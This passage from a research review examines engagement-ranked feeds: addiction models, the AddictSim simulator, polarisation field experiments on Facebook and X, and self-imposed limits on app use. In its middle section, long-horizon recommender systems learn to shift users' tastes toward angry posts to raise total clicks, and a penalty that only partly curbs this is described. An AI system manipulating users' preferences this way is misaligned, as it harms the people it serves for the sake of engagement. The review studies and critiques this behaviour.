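A company could ask people how long they want to spend on the app and compare the answer with how long they stay. On the more moreish feed in the table, users would want 10 items and watch 14. The company could also track the number of visits. As p rises, people with better things to do stop coming while those who remain stay longer, so longer average sessions combined with fewer users are a warning sign.

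Another suggested test is whether people are more satisfied after longer sessions. In the model, satisfaction eventually rises with session length if q is greater than p and falls if p is greater than q. This test can miss a harmful change. On the more moreish feed, satisfaction falls with session length up to about nine items, then rises, so the longest sessions would look healthy. Comparing average satisfaction before and after the change would reveal the harm.

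Design features can also help show whether impulse is keeping people on a feed. A suggested break gives the reflective self a chance to leave, so if many people leave at the first break, impulse was probably holding them. Autoplay removes a chance to leave, so if it adds far more viewing of celebrity gossip than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Even offering more choice can backfire. If each thumbnail independently has a 20% chance of grabbing the impulsive self, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will.

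Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks what users can do for themselves. One of his examples is a person who wants calm music while working but finds it hard to turn off a favourite singer. Suppose she listens to ten songs when the service plays the singer and four when it plays calm music. If she always accepts calm music, she has to refuse the singer more than 60% of the time before calm music brings the service more listening. Each refusal means giving up some pleasure now for better recommendations later, so it is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. Shirali proves that users who plan beyond a critical horizon can steer the algorithm, while the rest end up serving its objective. Adding a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, shortens this horizon considerably. X's "not interested"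 button is roughly this kind of signal.

All of this assumes that the reflective self's judgment matches the user's true interest, but a person who thinks every joke is a waste of time may be wrong about what is good for them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) separates an item's "enrichment" from its "temptation", and deliberately leaves open whether enrichment means stated preferences, long-term benefit or something else. A company applying either model would have to decide what counts as the user's true interest.

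Kleinberg and colleagues do not estimate p, q or v for any real feed. Experiments find that many people have trouble controlling their use, which suggests that p is above zero for them, but the experiments do not show how p varies between feeds. The model also leaves out habit, since the chance that the next video grabs the user is the same on the first visit as on the thousandth. A theory of addiction has to explain how past use changes present appetite.

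### A stock of past use

The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy proposed the standard economic model of addiction in 1988. It gives each person a stock, S, that sums up past consumption:

next period's stock = (1 − δ) × this period's stock + this period's consumption

The number δ, between 0 and 1, is the rate at which the effect of past use fades. If δ is 0.5 and someone who starts from zero uses an app for an hour every day, the stock rises to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and levels off at 2. If they stop, the stock halves each day. A larger stock makes another hour more attractive, an effect called reinforcement. It can also lower the person's overall enjoyment, so that they need more use to feel as good as before and feel worse without the app.

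In Becker and Murphy's version, the person foresees all this and takes up the habit only if it is worth it overall. In the two-selves model, by contrast, people do things they would rather not do. *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse* (2026) explains that Becker and Murphy's theory makes testable predictions. Consumption today and tomorrow should move together, and a lasting price rise may reduce use more in the long run than in the short run, because the stock takes time to run down.

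Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, fitted an equation of this type to logs from short-video apps. One dataset covers 10,000 volunteers and about a million viewings. The other, from the Chinese app Kuaishou, covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos. Whenever a user paused for more than an hour, the researchers counted a new session. For each video they estimated:

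preference = aC − ½bC² + wCT + noise

Here C is the logarithm of the time spent on the current video, and T is the stock of earlier viewing in the session. The coefficient a measures the initial appeal of watching, b measures how quickly the appeal wears off, and w measures how much earlier viewing adds to it. Preference is the predicted chance of a click plus the fraction of the video the user watched.

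Xu and colleagues treat a positive w as a sign of addiction and a/b as its duration. On average w was positive in both datasets, and the durations were 6.7 and 4.9 minutes. They interpret what follows as fatigue. They found almost no such pattern on the shopping site Taobao. On an app that mixes formats, the pattern lasted about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video.

A rise in predicted preference over five to seven minutes should not be called addiction, since someone settling into a good album or a lesson could produce the same curve. The logs do not record whether anyone wanted to stop, so they cannot show even compulsive use. The equation also resets after an hour's pause, so it cannot detect craving or withdrawal between sessions. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025), which models overuse with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximise a reward),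 distinguishes social media overuse from drug addiction, attributing the overuse to difficulty in weighing immediate rewards against long-term benefits.

The statistics raise further doubts:

- Watching more of a video raises both sides of the equation, because time watched determines C and also counts towards preference. Some of the fit is therefore automatic.
- The stock hardly accumulates. As printed, the formula gives the first three videos in a session weights of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. If the weights were meant to run backwards from the current video, the stock would mostly reflect the last video watched.
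- C refers to a single video, so a/b is the point at which the appeal of one video peaks if there is no earlier viewing. Xu and colleagues read it as minutes of a session without explaining the conversion.
- They cite a study of students who watched for 5.63 minutes per view as consistent with their result, but that study was about video lectures.

The differences between users do not fit addiction neatly either. People with 100 to 200 views had the highest w, while those with more than 300 had a moderate one. Xu and colleagues also conclude that young people are more prone to addiction, because 35.9% of the users with a positive w were aged 18 to 35, compared with 34.1% who were middle-aged and 30.0% who were older. These percentages add up to 100, so they give the group's age mix, not the risk at each age. Comparing risks would require the total number of users of each age in the data.

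The same team used the equation to train AddictSim, a language model that predicts how long a given user will watch a given video. On the volunteer data, its error in predicting total watch time for a session was about 11% lower than that of the next best training method. The researchers then used AddictSim to test two re-ranking methods that mix in more varied and less popular videos. The estimated duration fell from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w became negative.

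This is weak evidence that variety would help real people. The same addiction equation supplied the reward in AddictSim's training and scored the simulated viewers, so any mistake in it affects both steps. No human watched the re-ranked feeds. The paper's conclusion also mentions that the simulator could be used commercially to find the point at which adult users tire of similar videos and to schedule content so that they stay longer without burning out.

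### When a system is rewarded for changing tastes

In the models so far, the feed adapts to the user's tastes but doesn't change them. Recommender systems trained to maximise engagement over weeks or months can get more of it by changing those tastes.

Suppose a hypothetical user clicks on local news 30% of the time and on angry political posts 20% of the time, but ten days of angry posts would raise her click rate on them to 60%. A system shows her one post a day. If it is rewarded only for that day's click, it will choose local news. Over 30 days, local news would bring 30 × 0.3 = 9 clicks, while angry posts would bring (10 × 0.2) + (20 × 0.6) = 14. A system rewarded for the 30-day total will therefore show her angry posts from the start, even though they get fewer clicks for the first ten days. It can learn by trial and error that this sequence gets more clicks overall.

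*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) lists reasons why some tastes may lead to more engagement than others. There may be more content to satisfy them, or people who hold them strongly may engage more than people with mild interests. People with some tastes may also be easier to predict. Ordinary engagement measures do not penalize changing a person's preferences, so a system that completely replaced them would score well as long as the person kept clicking.

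Their remedy begins with estimating how a new system would change people's preferences before it goes live. They train a model on records of what an existing system showed people and which items those people chose, and use it to infer how each person's preferences changed. Then they simulate the new system by letting it pick a list of items, having the model predict the user's choice, adding that choice to the user's history and repeating. They get the estimate from many such runs. The method needs an assumption about how choices reflect preferences, because the records don't show preferences directly.

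To judge how a recommender changes users' preferences, Carroll and colleagues name "safe shifts" that they consider unlikely to be harmful and treat large departures from them as suspect. They do not try to define a good change. In one safe shift, the user's preferences stay as they were at the start. In the other, they develop as they would have with a random feed, a rough substitute for having no recommender. During training, each item the user chooses earns the system three rewards, based on the user's current preferences, their starting preferences and the preferences a random feed would have produced.

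In the invented example, suppose that a random feed would have left the woman's tastes unchanged. Local news then earns 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 a day, or 27 over 30 days. Angry posts earn 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 a day for ten days and 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.0 a day after that, for a total of 26. The system now selects local news, but over more than 40 days angry posts would again earn more. The penalty reduces the incentive without removing it, and its strength depends on weights someone has to choose.

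Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. Everyone started with similar tastes, and the simulation included regions of taste in which users chose more predictably. This table gives the average total value of the items that users chose, judged by each set of preferences:

| System | Current preferences | Starting preferences | Preferences under a random feed |
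|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Rewarded over a long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system produced the most engagement, with items that users would originally have assigned negative value. The system rewarded only for the next choice moved users in the same direction, but less, so a short horizon only partly solves the problem.

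The penalty worked, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%, which is more than the slight loss the paper describes. When the researchers trained the systems on their learned model of users instead of the true one, the loss was about 14%. The learned model also overestimated the combined score of the system without the penalty, at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but it still ranked the systems correctly.

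Real users may not behave like the simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues say they designed their simulation so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive, and that not every real setting will have this property. Sparr's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022), builds on a simulation by Charles Evans and Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which a simple learning system began to tamper with users' preferences, given the assumption that seeing opposing views makes people more polarised. Sparr is similarly cautious, stating that his own simulations are not meant to prove that such tampering is happening now.

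Companies including YouTube and Meta have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, so the concern is not purely theoretical. But the main weights that X published in August 2026 reward reactions to a single post, so they give little credit for a change in taste that increases engagement only weeks later. To find out whether a deployed system shifts preferences, outsiders would need to know its reward and time horizon, and measure users' tastes by something other than clicks.

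The baselines are also open to objection. A random feed is an odd standard of what is natural, since nobody chooses their reading at random. An earlier algorithm may already have shaped people's starting preferences. Carroll and colleagues propose estimating what people's tastes would have been under a different system from the beginning, but this relies on the same kind of learned model. The penalty would also count against a feed that gradually taught someone to enjoy opera, even if they had asked for that.

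Users could protect themselves from opinion drift by clicking less. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), a simulated user who gradually stops clicking keeps their opinion from drifting far in the long run, but also gives up the benefit of the content.

### When other people's clicks set the ranking

A feed can also become more extreme without changing anyone's tastes. *Opinion Dynamics via Search Engines (and other Algorithmic Gatekeepers)* (Germano and Sobbrio, 2018) models a ranking that depends on what earlier readers clicked. The model produces an "advantage of the fewer", in which websites reporting a particular claim attract more traffic in total when there are fewer of them, so false reports can benefit from being rare. Popularity ranking also has a benefit in the model, since it tends to pool readers' knowledge when they give enough feedback. Personalised ranking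 hinders this pooling.

D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues tested a later version of this idea in an experiment, reported in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026, first released in October 2025). Each participant saw ten news stories about the same event, two from each of five political positions between extreme left and extreme right. They clicked on one story, read it and said whether they would like or share it on social media.

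The algorithm ranks stories by popularity. A click adds 1 point, and a click followed by a like or share adds 1 + η points. The number λ sets the degree of personalisation. When λ is 0, everybody sees the same ranking, and when λ is 1, the left, centre and right each have their own ranking, which ignores clicks from outside the group.

The researchers first measured how people behave by showing 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of stories in May and June 2025. Moving a story up one place made a click about 9% more likely, so the top story was roughly twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People in the extreme and centrist groups clicked on stories that matched their own political position about 1.5 to 2 times as often as chance would predict. Participants with extreme views said they would like or share about half of what they read, compared with 30% to 40% for moderates and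 centrists.

Together these habits can create a feedback loop. With η at 100, a click from someone on the extreme right, who likes or shares 47% of the time, adds an average of 1 + (100 × 0.47) = 48 points. A click from a moderate who does so 35% of the time adds 36. Stories that extreme readers favour therefore rise in the right's ranking, where moderates see them sooner and click them more often. Those clicks push the stories up further, even if nobody's opinion has changed.

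The main experiment compared a plain ranking (η = 0, λ = 0) with one that used both engagement and personalisation at full strength (η = 100, λ = 1). The 1,534 participants took part in 24 separate runs, three for each ranking on each of four topics: gender policy, vaccination, immigration and climate change. Under the second ranking, left- and right-leaning participants clicked on extreme stories from their own side about 20% more often and on centrist stories 15% to 20% less often. Centrists' choices did not change significantly. In the ranking shown to right-leaning participants, extreme-right stories rose from an average position of 7.7 to 3.2.

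The researchers assigned participants to rankings at random, so the experiment is good evidence that combining personalisation with a reward for likes and shares changes what people click on. It does not show how much each feature contributes, because no group had one without the other. In simulations that varied them separately, both made clicks more extreme, and personalisation had the stronger effect on the gap between left and right. If that is correct, a platform that reduced its reward for likes and shares but kept its personalised rankings would leave much of the problem in place.

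The statistical support is also weaker than one would expect from the number of participants, because their clicks were not independent. Later participants saw rankings that earlier ones had shaped. D'Ignazi and colleagues found the same pattern of significant results when they grouped consecutive clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. But if each run counts as one observation, there are only three per condition for each topic, too few for a significance test. The increase in extreme clicks was also not significant for climate change, and the gap between left and right did not widen for gender policy.

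The experiment measured clicks, but a person can click on an extreme story out of curiosity or to disagree with it. Each participant saw one list per topic, so the results cannot show whether seeing such lists for weeks would change people's opinions or make them dislike the other side more.

The setting also differed from a real feed. Participants had to click on exactly one of ten political stories, each labelled left, centre or right, and could not scroll away to something non-political. A like or share counted 101 times as much as a plain click, a much larger gap than the tenfold one between a reply and a like in X's August 2026 weights. But real platforms also collect comments and other reactions, while each participant could add at most one like or share per story. D'Ignazi and colleagues think the loop could be stronger where people can react more freely.

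## Field experiments on feeds and political attitudes

D'Ignazi and colleagues counted clicks on a single list of news stories. To learn whether feeds change what people think, researchers have to alter the feeds people use every day, wait days or months, and then survey the users. Some researchers have done this with help from a platform, and others without one, by paying users to change a setting or asking them to install a browser extension that rearranges posts before they appear.

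Most of these experiments report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. For affective polarisation, one SD is roughly 23 degrees on the feeling thermometer. This conversion is based on an estimate by the economists Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, who found that the gap between Americans' feelings toward their own party and the other party grew from about 25 degrees in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, or by 1.08 SD.

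### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

University researchers and Meta staff jointly ran three experiments around the November 2020 US presidential election. According to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023), Meta could refuse a design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, and the university researchers had the final say over what they published.

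The simplest change was to stop ranking posts. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, some of whom got a feed with the newest posts first. According to Tech Policy Press, the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen had suggested that such a feed could improve Facebook.

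Participants with the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook they saw fewer uncivil and hateful posts, but the share of posts from untrustworthy sources was more than 50% higher than under Meta's ranking. Their feelings toward the two parties did not detectably change. The estimated effect on affective polarisation was zero, give or take about 0.03 SD (less than one degree).

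A second experiment removed all reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds for three months. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) reports that these users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked on less of what they saw. Polarisation again stayed the same, but the participants knew less about the news, by about 0.07 standard deviations. Andrew Guess, who led both studies, told Princeton SPIA that more reshared content comes from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones, so on balance reshares inform people.

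The third experiment tested whether echo chambers polarise people. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured how common echo chambers were. The median American user got about half of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 15% from those on the other side. Only about 7% of the feed was political. The researchers then recruited 23,377 users and, for half of them, moved posts from like-minded sources as far down the feed as they could without leaving it nearly empty. Over three months, like-minded sources made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group.

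The eight main measures of political attitudes did not change, including affective polarisation, extremity of views and belief in false claims. The researchers also found no significant effect in any of 272 comparisons within subgroups such as liberals, conservatives and people with little political knowledge. Users partly offset the change to their feeds by becoming more likely to react to the like-minded posts they still saw.

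The make-up of the altered feed may explain much of this result. On a typical day a participant saw 92 like-minded posts instead of 143, but sources with no clear leaning filled more of the freed space than sources on the other side did. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15% of the feed to 2.81%, about one fewer a day. If hostile posts are what makes people dislike their opponents, the experiment did little to reduce the cause.

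Nyhan and colleagues offer other explanations. People are hard to persuade in the middle of a bitter election, and removing like-minded posts may have less effect than adding them would. Three months with a different feed may not undo years of earlier use, although the effects were no different for long-time Facebook users. The ordinary feed used for comparison was also milder than it had once been, because Facebook had already reduced the partisan content it circulated.

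### Switching X's algorithm on and off

All three Meta experiments changed a ranking that most participants had already used for years. If an algorithm affects attitudes early and the effects last, switching it off later would change little. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested this by switching an algorithm on as well as off.

In 2023, X users could choose between the algorithmic For You feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The polling company YouGov recruited American users, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of the two feeds and paid them a few dollars to stay on it. Seven weeks later, 4,965 people completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 24% of the participants had been using the chronological feed, so some people switched the algorithm on, some switched it off and the rest kept the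 feed they already had.

The table gives the results for four of the outcomes, with each row showing an average percentage:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched algorithm on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses X at least as much as before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Policy priorities that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
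| Finds the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |

Switching the algorithm on moved all four figures significantly, bringing them close to the levels among people who had used it all along. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, views moved to the right by 0.12 SD. Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by only 0.02 SD, also to the right. That comparison included 3,759 people, so the researchers would almost certainly have detected a reversal as large as the original shift.

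People's views on some issues moved closer to those of Republicans, but their party loyalty and affective polarisation did not change. The estimated effects on a combined measure of the two were −0.004 SD for switching on and 0.002 SD for switching off.

To find out why switching off the algorithm had so little effect, Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that several hundred participants would see under each setting. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts rose from 15% to 17%, and liberal posts from 32% to 33%. Even the algorithmic feed had nearly twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample with more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

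Users who had switched the algorithm on followed more conservative accounts than those who had not, and conservative activists in particular (by 0.18 SD). These choices changed their chronological feeds, which now contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. A user who discovers an activist through the algorithm and follows him will keep seeing his posts after turning the algorithm off. The same could have happened in the Meta experiments, whose participants had been choosing accounts under an algorithm's influence long before they received a chronological feed.

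The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that views moved. The data on whom people followed after switching the algorithmic feed on cover only 556 participants. More importantly, the people who switched it on differed from those who switched it off. Those who began on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such traits did not change the results, but the groups may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure. Someone who likes to control what they see might react more strongly to losing that control.

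The shift seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, with Democrats hardly affected, though the sample is too small to be sure. Engagement optimisation also may not push people to the right everywhere. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promoted whatever was engaging, which at that time and place happened to be conservative. The same method might favour the left in another country or on a platform with different users.

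### Moving hostile posts up and down

Changing a whole feed changes many things at once. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one kind of post and left the rest of the feed as X had ranked it. *Science* published their study, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, in 2025.

Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed as it loaded. A language model picked out the political posts and checked each one for eight attitudes, including hostility toward the other party, opposition to cooperation between the parties, and support for undemocratic practices or partisan violence. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. For the first three days, the extension monitored the feed without changing it. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment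 (727 people, including a control group). In the other experiment (529 people, including a control group), it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics.

Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The first experiment removed 91% of the hostile posts, or roughly 15 a day, and the people who saw fewer of them later rated the opposing party 2.11 degrees warmer than the control group did. In the second experiment, the people who saw more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder than their control group did. Piccardi and colleagues equate these effects with three years or more of the national trend. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans.

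The extension also placed short surveys in the feed. On a 100-point scale, people with less hostile feeds reported about 5 points less anger and 4 points less sadness, and people with more hostile feeds reported more of both by similar amounts. None of these differences showed up in the survey after the experiment.

The two-degree figure is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees in the first experiment and from −4.79 to −0.17 in the second, so the true effects could be close to zero or twice as large as reported. However, feelings moved in the predicted direction in both experiments, which would be fairly unlikely to happen by chance. Few participants seem to have guessed what was being tested, since about three-quarters said they had noticed no effect on their use of X. This makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

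It is harder to explain why the second experiment, which raised exposure to hostile posts by only 23%, or about four a day, had as large an effect as removing fifteen. Adding hostile posts may have a larger effect than removing them, as Nyhan and colleagues suspected was true of like-minded posts. The intervals are so wide that the similarity could also be due to chance.

The participants were atypical users who identified with one of the two parties, used X on a computer, and had feeds in which at least 5% of posts were about politics or social issues. The experiment took place in the summer of 2024, during a presidential campaign. The same intervention would probably produce less than a two-degree change in someone who uses X to follow football.

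### What engagement ranking selects

If hostile posts make people colder toward their opponents, it matters whether ranking by engagement shows users more of those posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets from the ranked timeline and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user about every tweet.

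The ranked tweets were angrier (by 0.47 SD), more partisan (by 0.24 SD) and more hostile toward the reader's political opponents (also by 0.24 SD). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers said the ranked tweets made them feel worse about the other side (by 0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own. The comparison takes account of whom people chose to follow, so those choices cannot fully explain the differences.

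Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, to test whether the algorithm was simply finding angry tweets that people like. Overall, users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones (by 0.06 SD), but they liked the political tweets in the ranked timeline less (by 0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that ranking made people spend more time on the site, so revealed and stated preferences conflict for political posts.

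One remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. When the researchers re-sorted each user's twenty or so tweets this way, anger and partisanship fell. But the fall in partisanship came almost entirely from dropping tweets by the other side, and the fall in hostility from dropping attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents stayed about as common as before. Ranking the less hostile tweet higher when two were equally wanted solved much of this problem. It cut hostile posts sharply without pushing out posts by the other side. Platforms have far more than twenty posts to choose from, so they might also find civil posts from the other side that users would welcome.

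*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In the autumn of 2024, the researchers asked 715 American users about their basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and personal achievement, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed tended to express values like their own, with an average correlation of 0.30. The posts that the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to express values unlike the user's, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study Republicans' values matched the promoted posts slightly.

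Epstein and colleagues think replies may be responsible. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but Democrats in particular also replied to posts that did not, presumably to argue. Since X's published weights count a predicted reply far more than a predicted like, arguing with a post could lead the algorithm to show the user more posts to argue with. The evidence for this is slight. The study matched 961 reactions to values, and only about 7% of reactions were replies, so there were perhaps 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say the explanation still needs an experimental test.

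Platforms have a financial reason to care whether hostile posts hold people's attention. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts when they moved such posts, and concluded that a less hostile feed would cost a platform little. That conclusion is uncertain, because participants who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw instead of 0.74%, and liked 4.15% instead of 4.96%. Losing a sixth of its likes would matter to a platform, but the study was too small to show whether these drops were real.

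An earlier field experiment did find that hiding toxic content reduced engagement. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez Durán and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to hide toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People who saw less toxic material spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements, and what they wrote became less toxic too. The experiment measured engagement rather than feelings about political parties, and toxic content includes a lot of abuse unrelated to politics. But the result suggests why a company might hesitate to remove hostile posts even if its users would like them removed. It also suggests that hostility spreads from one user to the next, an effect that experiments on isolated individuals mostly miss.

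### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Participants | Length of change | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts first | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, 2020 | Three months | None detected |
| *Reshares on social media amplify political news* | No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook, 2020 | Three months | None detected |
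| Nyhan and colleagues | A third fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook, 2020 | Three months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on or off | 4,965 on X, 2023 | Seven weeks | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down or added | 1,256 on X, 2024 | Seven days | About two degrees in either direction |

The Meta experiments were much larger than the experiment on hostile posts and could have detected a change of about one degree. They would therefore have detected an effect of two degrees, so a missed small effect can't explain why the results differ.

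The most likely explanation for the differing results is that the experiments changed different things. Rearranging posts by date or source alters the amount of hostility only as a side effect. The like-minded experiment removed about one uncivil post a day, while Piccardi and colleagues removed about fifteen hostile ones. The two studies defined hostility differently, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large. Quattrociocchi similarly says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that adjusting the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while interventions aimed at animosity have a measurable effect.

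The platforms also differ. Nearly half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. A change in ranking can therefore affect much more political content on X. X's ownership, its users and attitudes to it also changed a good deal between 2020 and 2024.

The choice of outcome also matters. Most people have had years to form their feelings about the two parties, but fewer had a settled opinion in the summer of 2023 about a new set of criminal investigations. This helps explain why the X algorithm changed views on current events but not affective polarisation. It does not explain why the Meta experiments found no change in policy views either. A better explanation for that is that those experiments tested only the effect of removing the algorithm, not of introducing it.

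Findings on Twitter's ranking still conflict. Milli and colleagues found that it showed people more hostile posts in February 2023 and made them feel worse about their opponents as they read. Five months later, Gauthier and colleagues switched that ranking on for seven weeks and found no rise in affective polarisation. Perhaps the feeling wears off within hours, as the anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment may have done. The full ranked feed may also weaken the effect because it contains more entertainment than the chronological one. Or the platform could have changed its algorithm between the two studies.

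In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for a month, and an index of participants' political polarisation fell by 0.16 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues point out that this fits their explanation, because leaving a platform also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. But the largest part of the fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. Without that question, the effect halves and is no longer statistically significant. The two measures of how people felt about the parties showed no significant change.

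### The dispute over small effects

A sceptic can accept all these results and still doubt that feeds have done much to divide Americans. Affective polarisation in the United States had been rising for more than two decades before Facebook existed. Between 1996 and 2012, overall polarisation grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet. Other rich countries have the same platforms, but affective polarisation shows no common trend across them and has fallen in some. Americans also get a lot of partisan material from cable television and talk radio. A two-degree change after a week without hostile posts looks minor against a gap of about 50 degrees.

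These are good reasons to doubt that feeds are the main cause of the long rise in polarisation, but weaker reasons to dismiss their contribution since about 2012, when many more people, including older people, began to get political news from their phones.

The main reply is that the experiments measure only a small part of what a ranking system does. Each one changed the feeds of scattered individuals for between a week and three months. A participant's friends, the journalists she reads and the politicians she votes for kept their usual feeds, and people kept writing the kinds of posts that the old ranking rewarded. If ranking by engagement has made politicians ruder, their rude posts will appear in chronological feeds too, and comparing the two kinds of feed will miss that effect. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, adds in Science Media Centre Spain's collection of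 comments that journalists and political leaders carry what happens on X into other media. About 21% of American adults say they use X, but it also influences people who have never used it.

An effect too small for the Meta experiments to detect could add up to a very large one over a decade. The experiments could not rule out an effect of 0.03 SD over three months. If an effect of that size recurred every three months and never faded, it would reach 1.1 SD in a little over nine years, as much as the whole increase in American affective polarisation since 1978.

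It is equally compatible with no effect at all. The calculation assumes that each period adds as much as the one before, which is seldom true of persuasion. People get used to what they see, and those who already dislike the other party have less room to dislike it more. The observed shifts could also be one-off changes, so that a year of calmer feeds would leave people only two degrees warmer. Nobody knows which of these is right, because no experiment has altered people's feeds for years at a time. Effects on a whole society could also be smaller than effects on individuals, for example if people learned to get hostile posts past a ranking designed to demote them.

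The argument over accumulation applies less to the shift in policy views among X users. They shifted by five to seven percentage points in seven weeks, which is already a large change for political persuasion, though it occurred among the minority who had avoided the algorithm until then. People who had used the algorithm all along held much the same views as those who had just switched it on, so most of the shift to the right may happen within weeks of switching it on rather than building up steadily.

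Stray and colleagues' trial is also evidence that feeds can influence affective polarisation, but it too assigned rankings to individuals. A better test of the accumulated effect would change the feeds of whole towns or groups of friends at once and follow those people through several elections, and only a platform could run it.

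## Experiments and surveys on compulsive use of feeds and chatbots

Usage logs cannot show whether people are able to stop using a feed, which is a separate question from whether it changes their politics. Researchers therefore look for a conflict between what people choose in advance and what they do in the moment. Some offer people limits on their own future use, which someone happy with their habits has little reason to want. Others pay people to stay away and check what happens when the payments end, or turn off one feature, such as autoplay, and measure how much less people watch.

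### Limits, payments and habits

In a 2020 experiment reported in *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) tracked 1,933 American adults who spent an average of 153 minutes a day on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. About 60% of them, chosen at random, received a tool for setting a daily time limit on each app, with new limits taking effect the next day. When the time ran out, the app closed. Depending on the version of the tool, users could extend the limit at once, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

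The researchers encouraged people to set limits but did not pay them to do so. Still, 78% set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept using those limits into the final weeks. Over 12 weeks, the group with the limit-setting tool spent 22 fewer minutes a day (16%) on the six apps than the control group.

The delay before a limit took effect matters because someone choosing tomorrow's limit is not yet tempted by tomorrow's videos. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, though it would be worth nothing to people who always used their phones as much as they had planned. Participants were also partly unaware of the problem. The control group kept underestimating its future use by about six minutes a day, even though the researchers told people how much they had recently used the apps just before each prediction.

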